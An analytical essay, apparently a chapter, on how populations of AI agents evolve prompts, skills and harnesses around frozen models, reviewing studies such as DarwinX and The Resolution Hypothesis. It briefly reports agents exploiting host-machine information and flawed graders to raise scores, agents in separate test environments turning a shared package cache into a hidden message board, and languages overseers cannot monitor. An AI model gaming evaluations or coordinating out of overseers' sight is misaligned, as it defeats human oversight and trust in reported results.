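The numerator is the number of faithful copies the variant makes. The denominator is the average number of copies in the population, with a competitor's number set to 1. When the variant is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so each generation multiplies the variant's share by σQ, and the variant lasts only if σQ exceeds 1.

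Suppose a database skill with a backup instruction leaves 1.5 copies for every copy a rival leaves (σ = 1.5), but 40% of rewrites drop the instruction (Q = 0.6), so σQ = 0.9. Even if every agent starts with the backup version, only about 8% have it after ten generations, and the share keeps falling. More accurate copying can save the variant without making it more useful. If rewrites kept the instruction 80% of the time, σQ would be 1.2 and the share would settle at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1), which is 40%.

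Skills with more instructions are more easily lost through rewriting. If a skill works only when all its instructions survive, and each survives a rewrite with probability 0.97, then Q, the probability that the whole skill survives, is about 0.74 for ten instructions (0.97¹⁰) and about 0.54 for twenty. With σ = 1.5, the skill persists with ten instructions but disappears with twenty.

The calculation assumes:

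- a population so large that chance has no effect
- constant values of σ and Q
- competitors that all leave the same number of copies
- no rewrite that turns a competitor into the variant
- a complete replacement of the population by new copies in every generation

Agent populations often violate the last assumption, and this usually helps the variant. Computers copy files exactly, so a skill that agents download without editing has a Q very close to 1. DarwinX keeps each parent unchanged in its archive, and in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, surviving agents kept their prompts. The threshold matters more when agents reword a skill each time they pass it on, for instance if they explain a procedure to one another in messages and each writes down its own version.

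Q may not be constant either. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had 50 instances of a small language model, MistralOrca, pass a children's story down a chain. The first instance invented a story, and each later one received its predecessor's story with an instruction to tell it to a child. As in the telephone-game chains, there was no selection. The story changed in bursts, with stretches of unaltered copying between them. From generation 14 to 41, the stories stayed similar to one another. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations.

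This was a single chain with a model that is now old, and the paper calls its results preliminary. The paper measured similarity by shared words, so a faithful paraphrase would have counted as a change. It also simulated groups of ten agents, but its default instruction told each agent to combine the two stories it preferred, which introduced selection. Stories stayed closest to the originals when agents had to repeat one story. Even when agents were told to make only minor changes, the stories moved away from the first generation over ten rounds.

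The threshold also assumes that a lost instruction never returns, but a model may restore an instruction that it tends to write anyway. In their later telephone-game experiments, Perez and colleagues also used the lines they had fitted between starting and final values to estimate where this kind of drift ends. If a line has intercept I and slope s, and s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value towards I/(1 − s). For example, if I is 80 words and s is 0.2, the limit is 100 words. A 300-word prompt would shrink to 140 words after one chain of rewrites and to 108 after another.

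The direction of drift depends on the model. On average, texts became longer with GPT-4o-mini and shorter with GPT-3.5, so changing the rewriting model may also change which way prompts drift. The result of a single rewrite can be a poor predictor of the result after many. When the models wrote new texts inspired by old ones, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation but much more toxic after nine.

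### DarwinX

DarwinX combines selection, archiving and directed rewriting. Its archive is a tree in which each entry holds a harness, the edit that created it, its score on every task it tried, and the lessons from those attempts. To choose a parent, DarwinX usually takes the confirmed version with the largest gain accumulated along its lineage, and sometimes samples more widely. Zhang and colleagues use accumulated gains because versions are tested on different subsets of tasks, which makes their raw scores hard to compare.

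The model then proposes a small addition aimed at a task the agent fails or solves only sometimes. DarwinX runs parent and child several times on each task t and calculates Δ_t, the child's solve rate minus the parent's. A child qualifies if:

g = ΣΔ_t > 0 and R ≤ δ

Here g is the net gain over all tasks, R is the sum of the losses, and δ is the largest R the program allows. Suppose each task is attempted three times, and a child goes from no successes to two on one task, from one to two on another, and from three to two on a third. Then g is 2/3 and R is 1/3, so the child qualifies if δ is at least 1/3. The aim is to add solved tasks without losing old ones, but the rule allows small losses.

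A model reads the evidence and makes the final decision on whether to promote a new version. The program then tests the promoted version again, including on tasks its ancestors had already solved, before letting it guide the search. The archive also keeps rejected versions, because a version with a poor overall score may be the only one that solves a particular task.

The results come from an agent called Monet. The model stayed frozen in every comparison in the table, but the benchmarks differ in how similar the test tasks were to the tasks used for selection.

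| Benchmark | Frozen model | Tasks used for selection | Tasks used for the final test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 75.5% to 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (command-line tasks) | Opus 4.8 | 94 tasks | 41 other tasks | 61.0% to 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (website tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 300 synthetic requests | 1,260 real benchmark tasks | 43.5% to 93.0% |
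| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Opus 4.8 | None; harness from Terminal-Bench | 500 tasks | 84.2% after; no matched earlier score |

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of about 17 points. This includes a 3.4-point gain on SWE-bench, measured against a different harness that scored 80.8%. Without WebArena-Infinity, the average gain is about 6 points.

The WebArena-Infinity result is the best evidence that the selected changes work on new tasks, because no real benchmark task influenced the search. Evolution raised Monet's score by almost 50 points, but Monet began as a coding agent and was poorly prepared for browsers. GPT-5.5 with Browser Use, a standard browser harness, scored 86.1%, about 7 points below the evolved Monet.

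Invalid runs on this benchmark fell from 293 to 17, even though selection on scores could have encouraged cheating. In some of the earlier invalid runs, the agent had used information on the host machine that an ordinary user could not see. The evolved harness instructed the agent to state what a finished task should look like, make the change through the application and check that it had persisted. Zhang and colleagues caution that safeguards in the running system may have contributed to the fall.

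The Terminal-Bench result is harder to interpret because DarwinX used the same tasks to select versions and to test them. The evolved version also ran at the model's high effort setting, while the original ran at the default. Effort alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since another harness with GPT-5.5 reached only 78.0% at an even higher setting. The evolved harness had seven new skills, all for checking work against the task's requirements and none adding specialist knowledge. Of the 88 tasks with paired measurements, the evolved version did better on 36, the same on 43 and worse on 9.

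On TerminalWorld, which had properly separate test tasks, the merged harness solved 28 tasks, up from 25. A gain that small could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Four specialised versions solved between 24 and 27. A harness with skills from before the TerminalWorld search also solved 28, so the search may have added nothing.

The transfer results have a similar gap because they include no scores for the original Monet. The Terminal-Bench harness still worked on SWE-bench Verified, but we can't tell how much evolution contributed. With the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved agent scored 84.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with the 81.8% OpenAI reported for its own agent at the same effort. The harness seems compatible with a stronger model, but we can't tell how much of its advantage carried over.

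### Choosing the luckiest version

All of these systems use test scores to decide what to copy, but an agent's score varies even when the agent hasn't changed. The agent may choose a different command on the second attempt, or run out of time. When a system compares many candidates, it can easily select the luckiest one instead of the best.

Suppose a program tests 20 versions on 50 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version would score about 73%, though it would average only 60% on a new test.

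A version that is better than the others may still lose. If one of the 20 has a true success rate of 65% and the rest have 60%, the better version wins only about 15% of the time, compared with 5% if the choice were random.

We can also estimate how much of a winner's lead is real. When true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves, the expected real lead is:

real lead = observed lead × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

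V_true is the variance in true quality between versions, and V_noise is the variance due to luck in testing. Suppose true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, so V_true is 4, and V_noise is 48 as in the example. The winner of 20 versions then leads by about 13.5 points on average, but only about 1 point of that lead reflects higher true quality. With 16 times as many attempts, V_noise drops to 3 and the observed lead falls to about 5 points, of which nearly 3 reflect higher true quality.

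If scores depend mostly on luck, the covariance between a version's quality and its number of copies is close to zero. The population then changes mainly through drift and the biases of the rewriting model, even though the program's log shows a series of winning scores.

### Whether practical systems can identify improvements

*The Resolution Hypothesis* claims that the main obstacle to evolving agents with fixed models is the poor resolution of evaluations. It defines an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. If most available improvements are smaller than that, using a better model to rewrite prompts and skills won't help much unless it produces larger improvements.

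The study ran seven methods with six models on four benchmarks, though not in every combination. It repeated each evolution run at least eight times per setting and tested the resulting prompts, skills or harnesses repeatedly, for a total of 1,030 runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts. Repeating both separates the variation in scores when the same version is retested from the variation in the quality of versions when the same method is rerun.

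Published comparisons between methods turn out to be fragile. Across 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. The number of evolution runs that each method needs for a reliable comparison is roughly:

N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × V

Δ is the true difference between the methods, V is the variance of a score from one run tested once, and 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On Terminal-Bench the typical standard deviation was about 4.1 points, so V is about 16.8, and detecting a gap of 3.4 points takes 23 runs per method. One run used about 43 million tokens, so 23 runs would use about a billion before the final tests. With only one run per method, comparisons identified the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared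 with 25% for guessing.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills from its experience on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and the best skill reached 57.5%. That lead of about 8 points is weak evidence by itself that the model writes improvements, since luck could put the best of 100 equally good skills as much as 10 points above the average after 160 attempts each.

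A more careful analysis estimated how well the agent would do if it used the best skill for each task. The estimate was 61.8% for the real pool of skills and 58.4% for simulated pools of equally good skills. The skills therefore probably differ in useful ways, but perfect selection would gain only about 3.4 points beyond what the same calculation gives for identical skills. The skills may be too similar as well as too hard to tell apart, so the result does not show that rewriting is good enough.

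More direct evidence about selection comes from a second pool of 100 skills. Choosing between two skills by one attempt per task picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models that read the whole record of an attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. This was a severe test because one attempt at a task yields only a pass or a fail, and the study settled ties at random. A program that adds up results over many tasks has more information to choose by.

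Even so, adding up results was not enough in complete runs. The researchers took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA with two models and retested every intermediate version on the same 18 validation tasks, aiming for eight attempts per task instead of one. By the programs' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Runs that began with the same text also grew further apart in quality with each round, as separate populations do under drift.

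Some methods do report gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. The study examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from flawed grading. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the released grader treated every formula as an empty cell. Adding one sentence that told the agent to write computed values instead of formulas reproduced nearly the whole gain. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, a single added rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Where the researchers could repair the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

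Selection can clearly work when an edit has a large effect on many tasks, even if the developers didn't want that effect. Some large effects were legitimate. Two methods raised scores on ALFWorld, a simulated household, by 16 to 32 points with two of the models, because the original agent kept only the last two steps of its history. Changing that setting alone raised the score by 29 points in one run. DarwinX was not among the seven methods tested, but its gain on WebArena-Infinity is also much too large to attribute to noisy scores. Its gain of three tasks on TerminalWorld could be noise.

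### Better tests and their costs

The simplest remedy is to test each candidate more times. *The Resolution Hypothesis* tried this with SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 attempts at each validation task instead of using one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best evolved version's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version would sometimes score around 80% by luck and become the current best. Later versions could not beat that score, so the search stalled within four rounds.

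Repeated testing makes validation 16 times as expensive, and it can't produce improvements that the rewriting model didn't propose. DarwinX repeats tests more selectively. On Terminal-Bench, it first tries candidates three times per task on a subset of tasks, then tries those that may guide the search five times per task on the full set. This reduces the influence of luck but can't show whether a version will work on other tasks. On TerminalWorld, scores on the training subset rose from about 50% to 100%, but the final harness solved only 68.3% of the separate test tasks.

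Measuring behaviour during a task takes fewer runs. The study recorded how often an agent's checks displayed their error messages instead of hiding them, and this measure was 13 to 57 times less noisy than the final pass or fail. It can show that an edit has changed the agent's behaviour. But an agent that checks its work more often does not necessarily solve more tasks, and selecting for checking could fill the population with agents that run pointless checks.

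Developers can also test the rewriting model and the selection rule separately. They assess the rewriting model by generating many candidates and estimating how good the best ones are. They assess the selection rule by checking how well it chooses from a fixed set of candidates whose quality they have already measured over many attempts. If a system has stopped improving, these tests indicate whether it needs better edits or better ways of recognising them.

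The problem may be smaller when a program can score candidates exactly. Researchers have reported steadily accumulating gains from evolving code for graphics processors, where repeated tests are easy to run and their results vary less. *The Resolution Hypothesis* did not test such systems. Agents that carry out long tasks through many uncertain steps are harder to score, and a population of them needs either large improvements or a lot of testing before selection can reliably accumulate useful changes.

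## What fixed weights limit and what they leave open

Better tests help a population keep its best prompts and skills, but the weights still determine what a model can do with them. Training makes a model more capable by changing its weights, and the improvement appears under many different prompts. A population of agents built on a frozen model improves when more of them have useful files, though its best agent may be no better than before. An agent that loses its files can do only what the model can do without them.

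| | One model becomes more capable | A population evolves around a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gain lies | In the weights | In files, and in how many agents use each file |
| What descendants inherit | The old weights if developers continue training them, otherwise data and training methods | The text and code of prompts, skills, tools and memory |
| How fast a cycle runs | Usually weeks or months for a major training run | Minutes to days, depending mostly on the tests |
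| Who can copy the gain | Whoever has the weights | Anyone who can read the files |
| What disappears with the old model | Any ability that its successor's training does not reproduce | Little of the text, but some files become redundant or suit the new model badly |

Harnesses change faster than models in large part because they cost less to revise. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that most research groups cannot afford to train a model with frontier mathematical ability but can afford to revise a harness. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a live-streaming service whose operations teams add skills every week while the model stays the same.

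Skills can also be easier to copy than weights. The firm with the web shop can copy another firm's database skill in seconds, but it can't copy the weights of a model it rents. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, though, because its developer has published the weights.

### The argument for a ceiling

A frozen model is a fixed function that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. A prompt is part of the context, so choosing among prompts means choosing among inputs to that function. Selection can make the prompts with the highest success rates more common, but it can't raise the model's success rate with any given prompt. On this view, selection only reveals ability that the weights already support.

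The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues fits this view, because selection spread prompts that got the model to use an ability it already had.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a version of the ceiling. He asks which situations a frozen model can tell apart. Let obs(w) be the text that informs the model about situation w, and let F_θ be the function that the weights θ determine. The model can tell w₁ from w₂ if at least one prompt c leads to different outputs:

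S(θ) = {(w₁, w₂) : F_θ(c + obs(w₁)) ≠ F_θ(c + obs(w₂)) for some c}

The plus sign means one text follows the other. S(θ) already covers every possible prompt, so a new prompt cannot add a pair to it. For example, some older models converted every unfamiliar character to the same placeholder. If two customers' names differed only in such characters, the model received identical input for both, and no prompt could make it treat them differently.

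For a large modern model, this theorem probably rules out very little. It applies only to pairs that produce exactly the same output under every prompt, and even a tiny difference in one probability is enough to escape it. Most failures are less absolute, because the model has the relevant information but uses it unreliably. Dalla Riva accounts for these failures separately by splitting a model's prediction error into three parts:

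error = H(Y | C, W) + Δ(θ) + Γ(θ)

H is the uncertainty about the next token Y that would remain even if the model knew both the context C and the true situation W. Δ, the representational excess, comes from relevant distinctions that the model doesn't make. Γ, the decoding gap, comes from distinctions that the model makes but doesn't fully use when producing answers. Writing out intermediate steps can reduce Γ, but reducing Δ requires changing the weights. Dalla Riva leaves open how large Γ is in real models, so we can't tell from his result how much selection among prompts could achieve.

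The weights also limit the supply of good variants when a model writes them itself. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models read 60 records of their own runs and then edited their harnesses, with no test to check the edits. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell by 9.23 points. Its harness had begun to shorten each task's history, which deleted information the model needed and made runs longer. Luna treated the long runs as useless repetition and cut the history further, until some histories no longer included the user's requests. In each model family, the stronger model gained more from revising its harness.

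### What tools and memory add

Dalla Riva's proof assumes that obs(w), the text that describes a situation to the model, stays the same. A tool can change that text. In the example of the two names, a short script could print a numeric code for each character, and the same frozen model could then tell the customers apart. A model that multiplies badly can call a calculator. Other agents can copy these tools, so a population can acquire and pass on an ability that the model lacks in any single call.

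External memory extends the range of possible computations much further. A model can read only a limited length of text at once. If it also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, it is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states, and some computations are beyond it. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a read-write memory removes this restriction. He used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, left its weights unchanged and connected it to a memory through a simple loop:

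1. A program fetches the next prompt from memory and inserts any stored values that the prompt refers to.
2. The model receives the prompt and writes a reply.
3. The program finds instructions in the reply such as "set this variable to 1" and updates the memory. One of these instructions determines the next prompt.
4. The loop repeats until the next instruction is to halt.

The prompts imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Schuurmans chose a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program encoded on its tape. This one has only 15 states and two symbols. Each step depends only on the machine's state and the symbol it reads, and in one state the symbol makes no difference, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output and tested all 29, and the model replied correctly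 each time. Since every possible step is correct, a computation of any length is correct too.

We can infer little from this result about reliability in ordinary use. The model only had to apply short if-then rules, and Schuurmans describes even this behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, the prompts took effort to design, and he could not get reliable answers to rules with an "else" branch. He could also check every prompt that would occur, which nobody can do for an agent that answers customers' emails. If each call is correct 99.99% of the time and errors are independent, a task with 10,000 calls finishes without an error only about 37% of the time.

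The machine would also be impractically slow. Each call moves it one position along its tape, so at one second per call, a million steps would take more than 11 days. An ordinary computer could do them in a fraction of a second.

The theorem also assumes that someone has already written the program. It shows that suitable memory contents exist for any computation, but not that selection would find them or that the frozen model could write them. Universality also cannot explain why newer models are better, because Flan-U-PaLM already had it in 2023.

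One objection to the earlier result is that the program around the model did some of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accept that this weakens the result, and they remove the separate memory and the program that interpreted the replies. In their setup, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a short window of a long text, its output is added to the end of the text, and the window moves forward, so the text serves as the memory. With a single system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. This answers the objection, but the text must still be able to grow without limit, and the method is no more practical than the earlier one.

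Adding files can also make an agent worse. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measured how well agents still did on earlier tasks as their harnesses grew and the model's weights stayed fixed. The largest losses were 5.3% when the harness gained tools, 4.0% when it gained skills and 34.7% when it gained other agents to delegate to. The old abilities were still available, but the model could more easily make a bad choice because it had more options.

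### Whether evolved files help other models

If a gain lies in the files, some of it should survive when another model uses them. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Mastermind, a code-guessing game. Each skill is a short text that states when to use it, what steps to take and when to stop. Gemma-2-9B played games, and a language model then suggested improvements to the skills based on what had gone well or badly.

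The program screens a rewritten skill without playing new games by calculating how likely the frozen model would be to repeat its past actions under the new wording. It favours rewrites that make better-than-average actions more likely, and it limits the credit a rewrite can get for large changes in behaviour. It removes skills that perform poorly in later games. The final collection of skills took up only 816 tokens.

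With these skills, Gemma-2-9B's average score rose from 0.388 to 0.606. When every rewrite entered the collection without screening, the score was only 0.453, slightly below the 0.482 it reached with the starting skills, so selection seems to have mattered.

Mi and colleagues then gave the skills to three other models. Gemma-3-4B rose from 0.414 to 0.444, Qwen3-32B from 0.497 to 0.615 and Llama-3.3-70B from 0.613 to 0.647. All three gains are smaller than the original model's. If the reported standard deviations describe variation between the 50 games in each condition, only Qwen's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. With the skills, the original 9-billion-parameter model scored close to what Llama-3.3-70B scored without them.

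Other studies found much larger gains from transferred skills. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. Part of the benefit was still specific to the model, since GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% of tasks with Opus's skills and 69.8% with skills it had developed itself. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that skills are more portable when they draw on the experience of several models. Accuracy was 73.1% with such skills, against 36.0% to 59.4% with skills drawn from a single model's experience.

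Small differences in operating conditions can affect a harness's gains as much as a change of model family. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2 using GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The harness added 7.3 points at that setting but only 2.3 at medium and extra-high effort. The paper's tentative explanation is that the harness had adapted to how much the model could do before a task timed out. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also evolved a harness with GPT-5.4, and that harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 3.8 points, from 70.0% to 73.8%.

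A skill can also fail because the model can't follow it. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found that skills that helped frontier models had no effect on weak models or made them worse, even though the skills already contained the requirements that the weak models violated. Rewriting the skills to suit weak models helped. Copying a skill that works for one model therefore doesn't guarantee the same benefit for another.

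### A better harness compared with a newer model

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness with GPT-5.4 for each of three workplace benchmarks, then ran the harnesses unchanged with other models. Unlike the DarwinX transfer tests, theirs include every model's score with the original harness, which allows a direct comparison.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, original harness | GPT-5.5, original harness | GPT-5.4, evolved harness | GPT-5.5, evolved harness |
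|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (diagnosing server failures) | 40.0% | 50.8% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service requests) | 23.3% | 37.8% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench (finance tasks) | 57.1% | 59.6% | 83.2% | 84.9% |

On ITBench, the newer model added 10.8 points and the evolved harness added 35.0. On AutomationBench, they added 2.5 and 26.1 points, respectively. The gap was smaller on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where they added 14.5 and 20.4 points, but GPT-5.5 ran at a higher reasoning level there, so the model's version was not the only difference.

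These scores include tasks that the program used during evolution. On tasks it had not used, GPT-5.4 still gained 31.7, 15.1 and 29.3 points, so overfitting explains only a small part of the improvement. The harness also reduced the differences between models. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.4% on ITBench with the evolved harness, higher than either larger model.

The edits explain why such large gains were possible. One removed empty values from the model's requests before they reached a server that would reject them. Another replaced fragile spreadsheet edits with operations on whole rows. Others gave the model local conventions, such as which fields must change together. The first two let the model use ability it already had, which fits the ceiling argument, but the conventions supplied facts that even a more capable model could not guess.

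A newer model can also remove most of a harness's benefit. *Cortex* (2026) evolved a harness of coding rules and skills with Claude Haiku 4.5, raising that model's pass rate on one group of tasks from 20.8% to 87.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 88.9% of the same tasks without the harness and 94.4% with it. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison also overstates the effect of one generation of progress, because Sonnet is a larger class of model as well as a newer one. When the program retested the harness with Sonnet 5, two of the four items were no longer needed. A rule about the project's changelog still helped, perhaps because it recorded a requirement specific to that project.

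*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* predicts this pattern. Stronger models tend not to need the parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions. Parts that divide up the work or manage a limited context may remain useful, since any task longer than the context needs some kind of harness. The same is probably true of local facts like those in StarHarness, as long as the environment doesn't change.

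Broader comparisons disagree about whether models or harnesses matter more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the difference between the best and worst models, after adjusting for the benchmark and harness, was 5.2 times the corresponding difference between harnesses. In a small experiment on coding tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found 7.8 times as much variance between harnesses as between models. That ratio was high partly because the models in the experiment were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

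Both results depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that earlier studies of this kind ran each combination only once or twice, so a difference of a few points may be noise. How much a better harness helps compared with a newer model depends mostly on how far apart the two models are and how badly the original harness suits the task.

### Selection among trained models

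Models themselves can also form an evolving population. Dalla Riva distinguishes this from training, which he compares to development within one organism. Training adjusts one model's weights over many steps, but the half-trained versions are not competing organisms. The population consists of finished models, which developers deploy, fine-tune, use to train successors, or abandon. It meets the conditions for Darwinian selection if successors inherit much from their predecessors, models differ, and developers reuse successful models more often.

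This kind of selection can get past the limit on what prompts can do, because successors get different weights. Dalla Riva demonstrated it with tiny language models trained on Lisp code. The inherited trait was the share of the training code that still had its brackets. Models trained without any such code could not tell valid code from code with shuffled brackets, and models trained with more of it were better at telling them apart. When the program selected models for this ability, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that the commercial market meets all the conditions of his theory, and thinks small controlled populations are more likely to meet them.

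When a firm switches from one finished model to another, it changes how many agents run on each set of weights, without changing the weights themselves or selecting prompts. If many firms make the same switch, one model gains copies and the other loses them. This becomes evolution over generations of models only if developers then build successors from the popular models or copy their training methods.

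Selection among models can happen alongside selection among prompts, and the two can be hard to separate. Suppose 50 agents run on model A and 50 on model B, and 80% of A's agents but only 20% of B's have an instruction in their files to back up a database. Firms then delete 30 of A's agents at random and replace them with copies of B's agents, including their files. The share of agents with the instruction falls from 50% to 32%, although nobody selected for or against it. If the firms had kept the files of those 30 agents and changed only the model, the share would have stayed at 50%.

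Changing the models also changes which files are worth copying. In the Cortex tests, the harness raised Haiku's score by 66.7 points and Sonnet's by 5.6. In a population with 90% of its agents on Haiku, its average benefit would be about 61 points. With 90% on Sonnet, the benefit would be about 12 points, and a rival harness that had been worse could now spread.

The harness also affects which model looks best. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven models in five harnesses, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average in the Claude Code harness. A firm committed to that harness might reasonably choose a different model.

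Training can tie a model more closely to its harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A developer who trains on the most popular harness may therefore make that harness harder for users to leave. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* tries to avoid this dependence by varying the tools, skills and prompts during training, so the model learns to work from the current harness instead of memorising an old one.

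## What agents gain from building on each other's work

Selection can spread a good prompt through a population even if its agents never interact. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, an agent affected the others only by influencing which prompts the program copied. Agents in a network can also read one another's files, take on different parts of a job and leave tools for agents that start later.

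Suppose the firm with the web shop now runs ten assistants on the same code, and one of them writes a script that tests database changes before they go live. If the assistants work in isolation, only that assistant and its future copies have the script. If they share a folder, the other nine can have it within minutes, without the firm replacing any of them. The script also stays in the folder after the firm deletes the assistant that wrote it, so later assistants start with better tools even if their prompts are the same as before.

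When agents share a job, each one's success also depends on what the others do. An agent that only reviews code is useful when the other nine write it, but useless if they all only review too. The number of copies a prompt leaves, w in the Price equation, therefore depends on which other prompts are common, so a trait that spreads at first may stop spreading once most agents have it.

A group of agents can get better results without evolving in the population sense. For example, ten identical assistants could divide up a job and finish it sooner than one, even though no variant had left more copies than another.

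### Coordination through traces

Ants can organise their foraging without exchanging messages. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way back, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists equivalents for software agents, such as shared documents, code repositories and task queues. A trace stays available to any agent that looks, including agents created later.

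Whether agents coordinate this way can depend on a small detail of the harness. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that had a shared store but weren't told to collaborate or that others used it. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra accessed each other's material in 50 of 50 cases when they were given a general reminder to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it. All of them looked at the store once at the start, but without the reminder they didn't look again after their partner had written to it.

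The reminder is part of a prompt, so agents can inherit it. It could become common because it improves ordinary work. Coordination would then spread with it, much as accuracy fell along with token use in the market experiment.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* reports that in July 2026, agents in supposedly separate OpenAI test environments turned part of a shared package cache into a message board and used it to organise. This coordination does not by itself show evolution.

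Traces can themselves form a population if agents keep copying them. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents steadily decayed. The agents could send messages but kept no context from one turn to the next, so text lasted only if they kept rewriting it. Across many runs, they developed roles, rules for managing the store, and increasingly complex stories and myths.

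Jones and Hauert regard the decay as a source of evolutionary pressure. That seems reasonable for the texts, since only those that agents rewrite persist. But agents also change the texts they rewrite, and the telephone-game experiments by Perez and colleagues showed that rewriting alone can move texts in a consistent direction. To show selection here, we would need to know whether the texts that agents preserved differed from the ones they neglected in ways that the rewriting didn't cause.

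### Cumulative culture

Researchers on cultural evolution use "culture" to mean information that individuals get from one another and that can affect their behaviour. Culture is cumulative when innovations build on earlier ones over generations, so that later individuals can do things they could not have worked out alone.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports part of this process in languages that agents invented while working together. The languages varied, and new agents could learn some of them. Only fairly strong models invented languages, but agents running on weaker models were among those that could learn them. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, which is a weaker claim than saying it has happened. It also warns that agents might develop languages that people cannot monitor.

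By accumulating inventions, a group of agents can build things that its members would almost never build alone. Suppose a device needs ten parts, and each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of inventing any given part. One agent working alone invents all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance that at least one of 100 isolated agents does so is about one in a hundred million. If the agents pool their inventions, they lack a part only when all 100 fail to invent it, so they have the complete set with a probability of about 99.97%.

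The calculation overstates the group's advantage because it assumes that agents recognise useful parts, that parts from different agents fit together, and that sharing uses no resources. It also applies only to things with many parts. If a device has one part and each agent has a 1% chance of inventing it, the chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds is 63%, whether or not they share. A group whose members imitate each other, and so try fewer different ideas, will have a lower chance.

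*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) calls development cumulative when later contributions can still build on earlier ones. Its system, EvoX Genesis, has short-lived coding agents work one after another on a lasting project. One such project was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Repairs raised the number of test programs it handled correctly from 61 to 93 out of 100, and a later revision still handled all 93 correctly.

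A compiler can improve without selection as agents repair it one after another. If each version has exactly one successor, all of the improvement comes from transmission, as it did for the bidders that revised their own instructions. Selection would require several versions, some of which later agents continued more often than others.

In SwarmWorld, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler, many devices existed side by side, so selection had more to act on. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a short account of the experiment, describes hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated space with materials and a fixed set of possible actions. The agents designed devices and wrote the programs that operated them. A simulator with fixed rules determined whether a device worked, so agents could not make a bad design succeed by praising it.

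For the final test, the experimenters removed the agents and exposed the devices to disturbances the agents had not seen. An agent can keep a fragile device running for a long time by repairing it whenever it fails, which makes the device look better than it is. Without the agents, the test measured only the quality of the device and its controller.

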